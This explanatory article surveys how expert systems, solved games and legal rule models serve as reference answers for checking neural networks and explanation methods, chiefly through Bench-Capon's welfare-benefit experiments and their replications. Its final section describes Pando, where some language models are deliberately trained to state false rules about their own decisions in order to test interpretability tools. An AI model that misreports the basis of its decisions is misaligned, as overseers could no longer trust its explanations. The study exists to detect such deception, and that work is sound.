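# Expert systems, solved games and knowledge bases as reference answers for neural network interpretability

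## What would it mean to check a neural network against an expert system?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained neural network has learned and how it gets from an input to an output. This is needed because engineers design a training process, which sets millions or billions of numerical weights, and usually nobody knows what procedure those weights carry out. In older, "symbolic" AI, programmers put the knowledge in by hand, as rules, tables and formulas that anyone can read. So for a few small domains, researchers can compare a neural network, or an explanation of one, with an explicit statement of what there is to know. A rule set, proof, table or database used this way is a *reference*.

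### Convincing explanations that were wrong

Researchers want reference answers because interpretability has produced convincing explanations that later failed. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found what looked like a consistent pattern of meaning in the internal numbers of the language model BERT. When they repeated the experiments on the same model with a different set of sentences, they found that the pattern was illusory. In their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) cite this as one of many cases in which a plausible explanation of a network failed under further examination.

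Some methods produce explanations even when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 brain-scanning study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people. The scans appeared to show brain activity related to the people's emotions because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. The paper repeats the exercise on a BERT with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the untrained network's internal values still correlated with whether a review was positive. A standard statistical correction removes those correlations, but the paper also collects harder cases, which cover most of the field's main methods.

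Verbal explanations have the same weakness. Natural language autoencoders turn a network's internal numbers into sentences and back again. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a sentence about a model deciding to soften bad news can be highly plausible and still unfaithful to the model. A useful check must be able to refute such an explanation, which is possible if somebody wrote down the right answer beforehand.

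### What symbolic AI left behind

An *expert system* is a program that reaches conclusions by applying rules written down from human experts or legal texts. A well-known example is MYCIN, built by Stanford researchers in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections. Its two main parts, described in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, are a *knowledge base*, which stores facts and rules, and an inference engine, which applies them. Most of the rules have the form "If A and B, then C". Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* prints one of the roughly 500 rules, RULE036. Under this rule, if an organism is gram-negative (a staining result), rod-shaped and anaerobic (it lives without oxygen), there is suggestive evidence (0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1) that it is bacteroides. If a physician asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus, the program printed the number of the relevant rule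 and the clause that had failed. A language model can also print a reason for its answer, but there is no guarantee that the reason played any part in producing the answer.

Games provide more exact references. A game is solved when the result of perfect play is known, either from the starting position only (weakly solved) or from every legal position (strongly solved). *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) reported that checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, is a draw if neither side errs. The whole solution to the matchstick game Nim fits in one sentence, which Shannon quotes in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950): the player to move is in a losing position if, when the pile sizes are written in binary one under another, every column has an even number of ones. Piles of 3, 5 and 6 give 011, 101 and 110, with two ones in each column, so the player to move is in a losing position.

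Chess is far too large for this, but its endings are not. An *endgame table*, or tablebase, holds the exact outcome of every position with few pieces. The computation runs backwards from checkmate. A position is a win if some move leads to a position already known to be lost for the opponent, a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent, and a draw if neither ever applies. *Op1*, an article from the free chess site Lichess, reports that tables cover all of the roughly 4.2 × 10¹⁴ legal positions with seven pieces, and that new tables cover about half of the eight-piece endings that arise in practice. One of these endings comes from a 1976 game between Petrosian and Korchnoi, which the players drew although White had a forced win.

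Where no exact answer was available, programmers wrote an *evaluation function*, a formula that scores a position without looking ahead. Shannon's illustrative version for chess gives each side a total and subtracts Black's from White's. A queen counts 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The king counts 200, so losing it outweighs everything else. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts half a point from its side's total, and each legal move adds a tenth of a point. If White has a rook against a bishop, material is otherwise equal, and White has one more doubled pawn and five fewer legal moves than Black, the score is 5 − 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, about a pawn's advantage. An exact evaluation would have only three values: won, drawn and lost.

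The last kind of reference is the curated catalogue, a hand-checked collection of single facts of the type "Paris is the capital of France".

These references are not equally reliable. An endgame table is right about every position in it, so a network that disagrees with the table has made a mistake. Shannon wrote that his chess principles "only have a kind of statistical validity", and a network may depart from his formula because it plays better chess. MYCIN's 0.6 is a physician's judgement expressed as a number.

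### Tools for looking inside a network

A neural network computes lists of numbers, called *activations*, layer by layer on the way to its output. A toy network might take in laboratory findings about a bacterium and have a layer of just two numbers. Suppose the layer gives (2.1, 0.3) and (1.8, 1.1) for two rod-shaped organisms, and (0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 1.3) for two round ones. A researcher labels the four by shape and fits a small model, called a *probe*, that predicts the label from the numbers. The probe will learn a rule like "rod if the first number is above 1". If it also sorts new organisms correctly, the layer carries information about shape, but this doesn't show that the network uses that information. Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses.

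An *intervention* can test such a hypothesis. The researcher changes activations, here by overwriting the 2.1 with 0.4, and checks whether the output becomes what it would be for a round organism. In Sharkey and colleagues' example, a language model receives "the capital of France is", and the experimenter swaps in activations from "the capital of Italy is" to see whether the output changes from Paris to Rome. The swap reveals only what differs between the two prompts, so it misses shared information, such as the fact that the answer is a city. A negative result is also hard to interpret, because networks often contain redundant routes, and another may take over when one is cut.

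Probes need labels, so they can find only what somebody thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder*, which needs no labels, is a second network trained to rebuild the activations from a large stock of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People then look at the inputs that activate a feature and guess what it stands for. They can be misled by the same illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues encountered, so it would help to have a reference answer to check the guess against.

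### One rule, four comparisons

If we leave out the 0.6 and consider only gram-negative organisms, RULE036 has two conditions: if the organism is a rod and anaerobic, it is bacteroides. A network trained on labelled cases can agree with this rule in its outputs, in the conditions those outputs depend on, in the information its activations carry, and in its *mechanism*, the step-by-step computation that produces the output. Agreement in one of these respects does not guarantee agreement in the next.

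Comparing outputs can miss that a network ignores one of the rule's two conditions. If 1,000 test cases include 20 anaerobic organisms that are round, a network that answers "bacteroides" for everything anaerobic, whatever its shape, gets those 20 wrong and scores 98%. If the test contains no such organisms, it scores 100%. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes a real case in which an image classifier recognised horses by a watermark. Every horse picture in the training data had the watermark, and nobody noticed because the test pictures came from the same collection.

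The remedy is a *dedicated test set* of cases in which a single condition decides the outcome. On anaerobic organisms, half of them rods and half round, the oxygen-only network's accuracy falls to 50%. To do well there, a network must have learned the *rationale*, the conditions that justify a decision. Researchers in AI and law have tried such test sets with the conditions for a welfare benefit. With two yes-or-no conditions there are only four kinds of case, and a network that gets all four right depends on both conditions. Real inputs have too many fields to test every combination.

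A network that passes may not hold shape and oxygen as two separate items in its activations. A simple way for an artificial neuron to compute "A and B" is to add one point for a rod and one for anaerobic, then answer "yes" at two points. At the layer that holds this total, a 1 could come from either condition. If all four combinations are equally common, the best possible probe for shape is right 75% of the time, since it has to guess whenever the total is 1. The network therefore uses the same conditions as the rule, but this layer carries a count that does not appear in the rule. An earlier layer may still hold shape on its own, so the finding depends on which layer the researcher examines, and also on the probe. Most probes are linear, meaning that they only add up weighted activations, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that when a linear probe fails,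 the information may still be present in a form it cannot recover.

The opposite failure is at least as common. Both conditions may be perfectly readable from a layer while the network computes its output from something else, such as a separate count, so overwriting the readable signal changes nothing. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models whose training task required a linguistic property, such as tense, with models whose task did not, and probes recovered the property about equally well from both. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, therefore distinguishes three grades of claim. A signal is weakly decodable if a probe works on data like its own training data, and strongly decodable if the same probe still works on deliberately altered inputs. Only the third grade, steerability, means that the model uses the signal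 in its decisions.

Agreement in mechanism is hard to define because the rule doesn't specify how to compute its conclusion. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it fetched every rule that had an identity in its conclusion, tested the conditions, and asked the physician for any missing information. Nobody expects a neural network to do that. A network might also work by exclusion, answering no if the organism is round, no if it tolerates oxygen, and yes otherwise. This is logically equivalent to the rule but is a different computation.

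Budding, building on the philosopher Martin Davies, proposes *tacit* knowledge as a more reasonable target, between conforming to a rule and knowing it explicitly. A system *conforms* to a rule if its inputs and outputs fit the rule. This is a weak claim because several rules can fit the same behaviour. A classifier that separates cats from dogs, for example, may conform to both a rule about ears and a rule about pupils. A system has *explicit* knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule and consults it, as expert systems do. It has tacit knowledge if nobody can read the rule off directly but some internal structure corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour. For the bacteria, this would mean one internal state for shape and another for oxygen, with a change to either altering the answer as the rule predicts, which interventions can test.

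A model can score much higher on its outputs than on checks of its mechanism. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined a model that translates questions into database queries. The model got 93.5% of the field names right but passed only 59% of the checks on whether it had found them by the intended route. The checks depend on thresholds that still lack a principled setting, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

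### Testing the network or testing the explanation

All these comparisons test the network, but researchers also use references to test explanation methods. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two notions of ground truth: the rule that generated the data, and whatever actually influences the model's prediction, including spurious correlations. Testing a network means checking whether the two match, while testing an explanation method means checking whether it correctly identifies the model's actual influences, even when they differ from the rule.

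If a method reports that the network in the earlier example attends only to oxygen, the report is correct. But a grader who uses the two-condition rule as the answer key will mark it wrong for leaving out shape, and will give full marks to a method that lists whatever the textbook mentions. Grading against the rule assumes that the network learned the rule. An alternative is to grade explanations on *fidelity*, the degree to which they reproduce what the network does, right or wrong. However, researchers usually measure fidelity on outputs alone, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note that explanations with similar fidelity scores can contradict one another.

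Researchers can make the assumption safer in two ways. They can compile a simple program directly into a network's weights, as Sharkey and colleagues describe, so that they know the mechanism exactly, though lessons from such toy networks may not carry over to large trained ones. They can also derive the reference answer from the network itself. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the importance of a part of the input as f(x) − f(x without that part). In artificial pictures of birds, the importance of the wings is how much the model's score drops when one deletes them, regardless of the rule behind the pictures.

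A third option is to train a network on a known rule and accept it only if its accuracy is high. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) assembled 720 language models trained to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden decision trees. Each tree asked one to four questions about ten named fields, and only models above 95% accuracy were included. A tree with four questions has sixteen end points, each with roughly 6% of the cases, so a model above 95% cannot have got a whole end point wrong. In the bacteria example, a network could reach 98% and still miss a condition because the cases that would reveal the error were rare. Here the cases are spread fairly evenly, so high accuracy is decent evidence that a model has not missed a condition. Zhong and colleagues claim no more than this, and do not say that the models encode their policies as trees.

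A trained network's accuracy does not show that it computes its answers by way of the rule. To confirm that it does, a researcher needs an interpretability method, which is what the experiment was supposed to test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists as an open question whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth.

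## Can a network decide legal cases correctly without having learned the law?

A benefit rule lists the conditions that a claimant has to meet, and a program can apply it to as many invented claimants as a researcher wants. This makes such rules convenient for testing whether a network that decides cases correctly also has the right rationale. Bench-Capon ran this experiment in *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (1993), and later researchers in AI and law have built on it.

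Legal concepts have "open texture" when no rule fixes their boundaries in advance, so somebody has to judge each new case. Neural networks looked attractive for such concepts because they could learn from past decisions without anyone analysing the concept first. Bench-Capon wanted to know whether a network could classify cases correctly, whether examining the network would reveal an acceptable rationale, and whether one could derive rules from it.

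### A benefit with six conditions

Bench-Capon invented a benefit that helps pensioners pay for visits to a spouse in hospital. A claimant qualifies only by meeting all six conditions:

1. The claimant is of pensionable age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man).
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
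5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

Slides by Steging (2022), who has repeated the experiment with colleagues, include a sample claimant who is an 84-year-old woman. She is in the UK, has paid four of her five contributions and has £1,569. Her spouse is an out-patient at a hospital 74 miles away, so she qualifies. She would not qualify if her spouse were an in-patient there.

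Bench-Capon invented a rule because nobody can judge a network's rationale in a real area of law that is poorly understood, and because an invented rule made it easy to generate training and test cases with chosen properties. The conditions still had to resemble real ones, so they include plain yes-or-no requirements, a threshold, a count, and two conditions in which one input changes the effect of another. Sex matters only for people between 60 and 65, and a long journey counts for or against the claimant depending on the type of patient. The rule has no open texture and appears to have some only to people who don't know the conditions, but Bench-Capon got broadly the same results after blurring the sharp boundaries.

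The six conditions depend on 12 inputs. Bench-Capon added 52 "noise" inputs that don't affect the outcome, to test whether irrelevant information would be a problem, and generated 2,400 training cases. Half were eligible. The 1,200 ineligible cases comprised 200 for each condition, designed to fail it, with all their other inputs set at random, so most failed several conditions at once. These are the *mixed* cases.

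Three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers, learned from these cases. They scored 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% on new cases generated in the same way. Bench-Capon thought this might be good enough even for a legal application.

He then kept five conditions satisfied and varied age from 0 to 100, for men and for women. The output should have been 0 below pensionable age and 1 above it. In the networks with one and two hidden layers, it stayed close to 1 at every age, even for children. The network with three hidden layers responded to age and sex, but it accepted people who were far too young and put the difference between men's and women's pensionable ages at 15 years instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three. When he varied the distance, all three networks gave an output close to 1 for both types of patient, as if the distance condition were always met.

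### How four conditions can give 99%

The networks could afford to ignore two conditions because a case that fails one of them usually fails another as well. Bench-Capon worked out how far this goes. Suppose that a network knows *k* of the six conditions and assumes that the rest hold. It catches the 200*k* cases designed to fail on a condition it knows. The other 1,200 − 200*k* cases have random values for the known conditions, and if each of these fails half the time, only a fraction 2^−*k* of the cases gets past all of them. The number of ineligible cases caught is therefore

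200*k* + (1,200 − 200*k*)(1 − 2^−*k*).

By this count, a network that has learned one condition correctly rejects 200 + 500 = 700 of the 1,200 ineligible cases. With two conditions it rejects 1,000, with three 1,125, and with four 800 + 375 = 1,175. It also gets all 1,200 eligible cases right, since they meet every condition. A network that has learned four of the six conditions therefore makes 25 errors in 2,400 cases, an accuracy of about 98.95%, very close to what the real networks achieved.

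Test cases that fail only one condition remove this help. When every ineligible case in the test set was of this *single-failure* type, the same networks' accuracy fell to 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33%.

Bench-Capon next trained new networks on 1,200 eligible cases and 1,200 single-failure cases. The network with three hidden layers never scored much above 80%. The other two scored about 98% on single-failure cases and responded far better to age and distance. They now reproduced the five-year difference between men and women, but put the age thresholds at 45 and 50, fifteen years too early. Their response to distance changed at almost exactly the right point for in-patients, but at about 40 miles instead of 50 for out-patients.

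The retrained network with one hidden layer scored 99.25% on the original mixed test, the same as its predecessor. The test therefore did not show that one of these networks had roughly learned pensionable age and the other had not learned it at all.

How worrying this is in practice depends on which kind of case a real archive holds. Bench-Capon suggested that people tend to claim a benefit only if they might get it, so real refusals may mostly be near misses, like the single-failure cases. He did not consider this conclusive, because it assumes that claimants understand the conditions. Someone who does not know the conditions also cannot check which kind of case their archive holds.

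Bench-Capon's attempt to extract rules from the network also depended on prior knowledge. He trained a network in reverse, with the decision as input and the claimant's details as output, and looked for outputs that deviated from a neutral 0.5. Being the patient's spouse came out at 0.995 and being absent from the UK at 0.016, both clear signals. But two of the noise variables, at 0.776 and 0.720, deviated more than sex did, at 0.354. Distance and patient type barely deviated, because an eligible claimant can have any value of either, provided the combination is right. Bench-Capon concluded that a network may help to evaluate a hypothesis about the rule but is much less useful for forming one.

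### The replication

These networks and their training set were small, even by the standards of a few years later. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) therefore repeated the experiment in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, using modern software and networks of the same three shapes. They trained on 2,400 cases as before and also on 50,000, and repeated the whole process, including generating the data, 50 times.

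Steging and colleagues also turned Bench-Capon's age and distance checks into test sets of 40,000 cases each. In the age test, every claimant meets the other five conditions, so age and sex alone decide the outcome. The distance test does the same for distance and patient type. They compare this with unit testing in software development, where a programmer checks one component at a time on inputs with known answers.

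The table gives mean accuracies in per cent for networks with one hidden layer, but the figures for 2,400 single-failure training cases are rounded and approximate.

| Training cases | Mixed test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 mixed | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| 2,400 single-failure | about 96 | about 91 | about 86 | about 86 |
| 50,000 mixed | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
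| 50,000 single-failure | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |

Half the claimants in the distance test are eligible, so a network that accepts everybody scores 50%. The networks in the top row scored 50.05%, so they had learned practically nothing about distance, although their overall accuracy was 98.97%.

Ignoring two conditions does not fully explain the networks' score of 72.39%. A network that ignored those two but knew the other four perfectly would get all the eligible cases and four-sixths of the ineligible ones right, and so score 83.3%. The networks rejected very few eligible people on the mixed test, so they must also have accepted many people who failed one of the four conditions they had supposedly learned.

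Training on twenty times as many mixed cases helped only a little, bringing overall accuracy to 99.8% but leaving accuracy on the distance test at 64%. The overall score is uninformative because a network could ignore both age and distance and still score 99.8%. Bench-Capon assumed that a random claimant fails each condition half the time, which overstates how many pass. Only 6 of the 32 possible contribution records contain four or more payments, and in the replication capital ranged up to £10,000, so about 70% of random claimants have too much. The chance of passing conditions 2 to 5 at random is therefore 6/32 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/10, or about 1.4%. Of the 2,400 cases, 400 were designed to fail on age or distance, and only about six of those would pass the other four conditions.

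Training on 50,000 single-failure cases did work. The output now switched at age 60 for women and 65 for men, and the distance test score rose to 97.17%. The mixed score fell slightly, from 99.80% to 99.64%. Steging reports a larger trade-off in the 2022 slides, where tailored training raised the score on a dedicated test from 63.24% to 97.66% but lowered overall accuracy from 99.79% to 98.03%. Choosing between the two networks by overall accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the one with the worse rationale.

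Steging and colleagues tested whether the age and distance conditions were too hard for networks of this size by cutting the rule down to those two conditions and removing the noise inputs. Networks with two hidden layers then scored 99.88% on the age test and 98.14% on the distance test, even after training on mixed cases, so they could learn both conditions. However, the simplification removed both the noise and the four conditions that had made age and distance almost redundant, and the result does not separate the effects of these two changes.

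Other learning methods also had trouble with the same data, though not always with the same conditions. *Arguments, rules and cases in law* (Steging, Renooij, Bench-Capon and colleagues, 2023) reviews these attempts. An association rule method had difficulty with distance and patient type. HeRo, a program that learns rules with exceptions, produced an accurate theory that left out the contributions altogether. A third method, in which an expert explains why misclassified cases fail, produced a very accurate set of rules after six explanations, but its threshold for distance was slightly wrong. All of these methods produce readable rules, so someone who knows the law can see when the contributions are missing, whereas finding the same omission in a neural network requires testing it.

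### Dutch tort law

An invented benefit might be unrepresentative, so Steging and colleagues turned to a real piece of law. Articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch civil code state when somebody who causes damage has a duty to repair it. The formal version has ten yes-or-no features and five conditions:

- There is damage.
- The act caused it.
- The act was unlawful. It broke an unwritten rule of proper social conduct, or it violated a right or a statutory duty without a ground of justification.
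- The act can be imputed to the person, because of fault, because the law makes the person answerable, or because common opinion does.
- If the act violated a statutory duty, the purpose of that duty was to protect against this kind of damage.

(The formulas in the paper attach the names "unlawfulness" and "imputability" the other way round, but the text of the articles and the sizes of the test sets both fit the version given here.)

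Ten features allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different cases, of which 112 carry a duty to repair. Networks trained on all 1,024 scored 100% or very nearly, but as Steging and colleagues remark, a lookup table would do just as well. The more realistic experiment used 500 training cases, which covered about 35% of the possible ones, and the networks still scored between 96.8% and 98.3% on all 1,024.

The dedicated test for imputability has 128 cases in which every other condition for a duty to repair is met. The networks scored between 91% and 94% on it, only slightly above the 87.5% that a network would score by ignoring imputability and always answering "yes". This baseline is high because an act is imputable if any one of the three grounds is present, which is true of seven of their eight combinations.

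Steging and colleagues also report that the network's mean output on the non-imputable cases was 0.875, where it should have been 0, and conclude that it got 87.5% of these cases wrong. This is inconsistent with their own accuracy table. The test has only 16 non-imputable cases, and if the network had got 14 of them wrong, its accuracy would have been at most 114/128, or 89.1%. But this network, which has three hidden layers, had a mean accuracy of 91.45%. That is about 11 errors, so it got at most 68% of the non-imputable cases wrong. The corresponding maximums are 70% for the network with one hidden layer and 45% for the one with two. Since 0.875 is exactly 14/16, it is probably the result for a single network instead of the average over 50 runs. The mean reported for unlawfulness, 0.018, has the same problem. It equals 1/56, or one error among the 56 lawful cases, but the accuracy in the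 table corresponds to about 12 errors.

Even so, the paper's conclusion that the networks "largely ignored the concept of imputability" is fairly well supported. The training set contained 35.35% of the 1,024 cases, or 362, which matches all 112 cases with a duty to repair plus 250 of the 912 without. On average, then, it would include only four or five of the 16 cases in which imputability alone decides, leaving 11 or 12 that the networks had never seen. If the networks got the familiar cases right, the ones with one and three hidden layers must have failed on almost every unfamiliar case. The perfect score on the imputable cases is also weak evidence that the networks learned the concept, because all of those cases were in the training data.

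### A model of the right to a fair trial

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial. In *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon built an explicit model of the article with the help of legal experts. The model starts from 32 *base-level factors*, which amount to yes-or-no questions about the facts of a case. These combine through 14 intermediate factors into five issues. In the version used to test networks, the verdict is "violation" if all five issues are true.

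*Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2023) used this model as a reference. Thousands of real judgments are available online, but experts would have had to read each one and answer the 32 questions by hand, so the researchers used the model to generate artificial cases. The networks never saw a case that the Court had decided, so the results concern the experts' account of Article 6.

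The study extends the dedicated test into a method with four steps:

1. Measure the network's ordinary performance and continue only if it is good enough.
2. Design a test set for each part of the rationale, using knowledge of the domain.
3. Run the network on these sets.
4. If it does badly on some of them, retrain it on cases tailored to the gap.

For each issue, the researchers generated 5,000 test cases in which the other four issues were true and the factors under the issue being tested were random. They scored the networks by the Matthews correlation coefficient, multiplied by 100. A score of 100 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance and −100 is wrong every time, so the scores are not percentages of correct answers. The means over 100 runs were as follows.

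| Network | Ordinary test | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issue 4 | Issue 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 99.49 | 100.0 | 99.80 | 93.09 | 99.99 | 94.94 |
| Tailored training | 99.90 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.34 | 100.0 | 99.08 |

Issue 1 depends on a single factor, and issues 2 and 4 each require three factors to be true together. Issues 3 and 5 are more complicated, and the network had learned them less well. The tailored training set again contained only refusals with a single false issue. It closed most of the gap and, in this study, also raised the ordinary score slightly. The failures were much milder than with the welfare benefit. One likely reason is that all the inputs are yes-or-no facts that matter to the verdict, with no noise and no numerical thresholds.

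Real legal data are scarcer and messier than this, so the researchers also trained the networks on small, inconsistent and incomplete datasets. They varied the number of cases from 10 to 40,000. Both kinds of training benefited from more data, and tailored training had its largest advantage with small sets, which are typical of AI and law. To make cases inconsistent, they reversed randomly chosen facts but kept the verdict. Tailored training stayed ahead on the ordinary test as long as fewer than about 30% of the facts (roughly ten per case) were wrong. At around 50%, both networks' accuracy collapsed. To make cases incomplete, they replaced facts with 0.5, representing "unknown". Tailored training was better at every level of missing information until no information remained.

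The damage was somewhat artificial. Steging and colleagues acknowledge that reversing verdicts, or groups of related facts, might be more realistic, and that the facts missing from real case files tend to be the irrelevant ones. A verdict may also be open to dispute. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025), from the same line of research, addresses this problem.

A more basic limitation is that steps 2 and 4 require already knowing the rule. The researchers acknowledge that where a full model of the domain exists, it would outperform the network in accuracy, rationale and explainability. The method is more useful where people know part of the law, since they can test for one condition without knowing the exact form of the others, as long as they know cases that clearly satisfy them. Steging and colleagues also tested these networks with SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributes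 to a decision. It showed which factors a network used, but it can't establish that the network combined them correctly.

### The same tests on language models

Nobody can calculate which conditions a language model's training allowed it to skip, because the model did not learn from a few thousand cases of known composition, but researchers can still test it on cases with known answers. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025), in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, generated puzzles based on the rule that one should believe a witness unless someone testifies that the witness is lying. For example, Alice says that the train is late, Bob says that Alice is lying, and so on. In a simple chain, the last witness is always credible, so one should believe Alice if the number of witnesses is odd and disbelieve her if it is even. A model cannot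 have memorised the answers, because a program writes the puzzles with random names and statements.

The models date from 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. On chains of up to 25 witnesses, GPT-4o got 72% right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 77%. GPT-4o did relatively well on odd chains, where the answer is "yes", and badly on even chains of four or more. It tended to accept Alice's statement by default, much as Bench-Capon's networks had treated the claimant as old enough. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved all 75 chains it was given, and its answers sometimes mentioned the odd-even pattern.

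In harder puzzles, several chains lead to Alice, and one should believe her only if every chain attacking her has an even length. For example, Bob and Charlie might both call Alice a liar, while Dan says that Charlie is lying. Nobody has challenged Bob, so one should not believe Alice. GPT-4o followed the chain through Charlie to Dan, left Bob out, and answered "yes". When the researchers shuffled the statements, its accuracy over all such puzzles rose from 52% to 75%, although the rule does not depend on their order. Accuracy was again a poor guide, because the correct answer was "no" in 91% of these puzzles, and a program that always answered "no" would have beaten all six models that took the full test. Even o1-preview made mistakes on a selection of the hardest puzzles.

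Newer models also fail on nested exceptions, though such findings can go out of date quickly. For *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) wrote 225 cases under rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly decided 61 of 68 cases about an invented spacecraft regulation. The researchers ran the seven failed cases ten times each, and all 70 answers were wrong, which suggests that the model systematically misread the rule. A prompt telling the model to consider each exemption separately reduced the wrongful rejections from seven to four but introduced 20 wrongful approvals.

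By April most of those failures had disappeared, under the same model name and without any announcement. A test of a commercial model therefore describes only the version running that day. Simpson and colleagues stress this drift because they work for Aethis, a company that is deploying a rule-based alternative. Their own system agreed with the reference in all 225 cases, but this was guaranteed because it executes the same formal rules that define the right answers.

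All these tests change a fact that matters and check whether the decision changes accordingly. A test can also change a fact that should not matter and check that the decision stays the same. In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) do both with criminal cases. Changing intent to negligence should alter the outcome, while changing the defendant's wealth or paraphrasing the story should not. They report that existing models often responded to irrelevant changes and confused similar statutes. Both kinds of test are needed, because a network that ignores age will pass any test of stability under changes of age, and one that responds to everything will pass any test of sensitivity. A weakness of the paper is that its formula for sensitivity counts every changed answer as a success, even when the model moves from the right statute to the wrong one.

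Real judgments have no formal rule for generating such pairs, but they do include the court's written reasons. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used these as the reference. Three senior law students, trained in the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, compared a model's written assessments with the Court's own in 22 cases. A prompt written by experts made the model's reasoning more comprehensive but did not make its predictions of the outcome more accurate. Three leading language models also graded the assessments. Their ratings were consistent but agreed only weakly with the students', so for now this kind of check needs people who know the law.

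## Do explanation methods recover rules that are known to be there?

Steging and colleagues found the gaps in the welfare networks by building a separate test for each condition, which they could do only because they knew the rule. People usually turn to explanation methods when they don't know the rule. Because the gaps in these networks are already known, researchers can use the networks to grade such methods. A good method should reveal that a network ignores distance.

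### SHAP and LIME on the welfare networks

SHAP and LIME are widely used methods that score each input by how much it contributes to a decision. SHAP uses the Shapley value, which game theorists invented to divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP starts from the network's average output, sets the inputs to their values in a given case one at a time, and records how much the output changes each time. The size of each change depends on the order, so SHAP averages over different orders. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the network on them, and fits a weighted sum that approximates the network's outputs on these copies.

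In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied SHAP and LIME to the welfare networks. They averaged the SHAP scores over 500 mixed cases and checked 120 individual LIME explanations, which did not contradict the SHAP results.

After 2,400 mixed training cases, the networks performed at chance on the distance condition (50.05%), and the SHAP scores showed this. Most of the relevant inputs scored well above the 52 noise inputs, but patient type was missing from the top 20 and distance scored about as low as noise. Anyone who knew that the benefit depends on distance would have noticed the problem without building a special test set. Sex was also missing from the top 20, but this is weaker evidence of a problem, because sex affects so few cases that it would score low even in a perfect network.

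After training on 50,000 mixed cases, the network got only 64.44% right when patient type and distance alone decided the outcome. Yet both inputs had high SHAP scores, as did every other relevant input except sex, so the chart suggested that the network had learned the rule. SHAP correctly showed that the network had started to use both inputs, but the network combined them incorrectly, and the scores do not measure how inputs are combined.

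### Why a ranking cannot show a combination

The distance condition is an *exclusive-or*, meaning that it holds if exactly one of two statements is true. Here the statements are "the patient is an in-patient" and "the hospital is far away". Steging and colleagues point out that Bench-Capon's reversed network missed the condition because neither input is informative on its own.

SHAP does better because it detects that the two inputs matter, but its averages reveal little about how they matter. Suppose that a network has only these two inputs, that all four combinations are equally common, and that it has learned the condition perfectly. Its average output is 0.5. For an in-patient at a nearby hospital, the output is 1. If SHAP fills in the patient type first, the expected output stays at 0.5, because half of the in-patients are nearby. Filling in the distance then raises it to 1. In the other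 order, filling in the patient type produces the whole increase. Averaged over both orders, each input contributes 0.25. The other three combinations also give contributions of 0.25 or −0.25, so the average absolute contribution is 0.25 for both inputs.

A second network has the condition backwards and gets every case wrong. Its contributions have the opposite signs, but their average size is still 0.25 for each input. A third network accepts everyone for whom at least one of the two statements is true, so it gets three of the four combinations right. Its contributions range in size from 0.125 to 0.375, but their average size is also 0.25 for each input. A bar chart of average contribution sizes would look the same for all three networks.

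### Hidden rules in language models

Zhong and colleagues tested newer methods on their 720 language models trained on hidden decision trees. They measured whether each method's output helps predict a model's decisions. GPT-5.1 received ten inputs labelled with the model's decisions, along with the method's output, and wrote down its guess at the rule. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 new inputs. They scored the method by how much it improved accuracy over the same procedure without it.

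A tool can look useful when simply asking the model would have worked as well. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a third of the models to state their true rule after each decision and a third to state a false one, and did not train the rest to explain themselves. For example, a model trained to state a false rule might decide by the level of oversight, logging and risk but state that it used the user's authorisation and trust score. Zhong and colleagues also prove that any tool can improve accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information that the tool's output carries about the decision beyond what the ten examples, the model's explanation and the new input provide.

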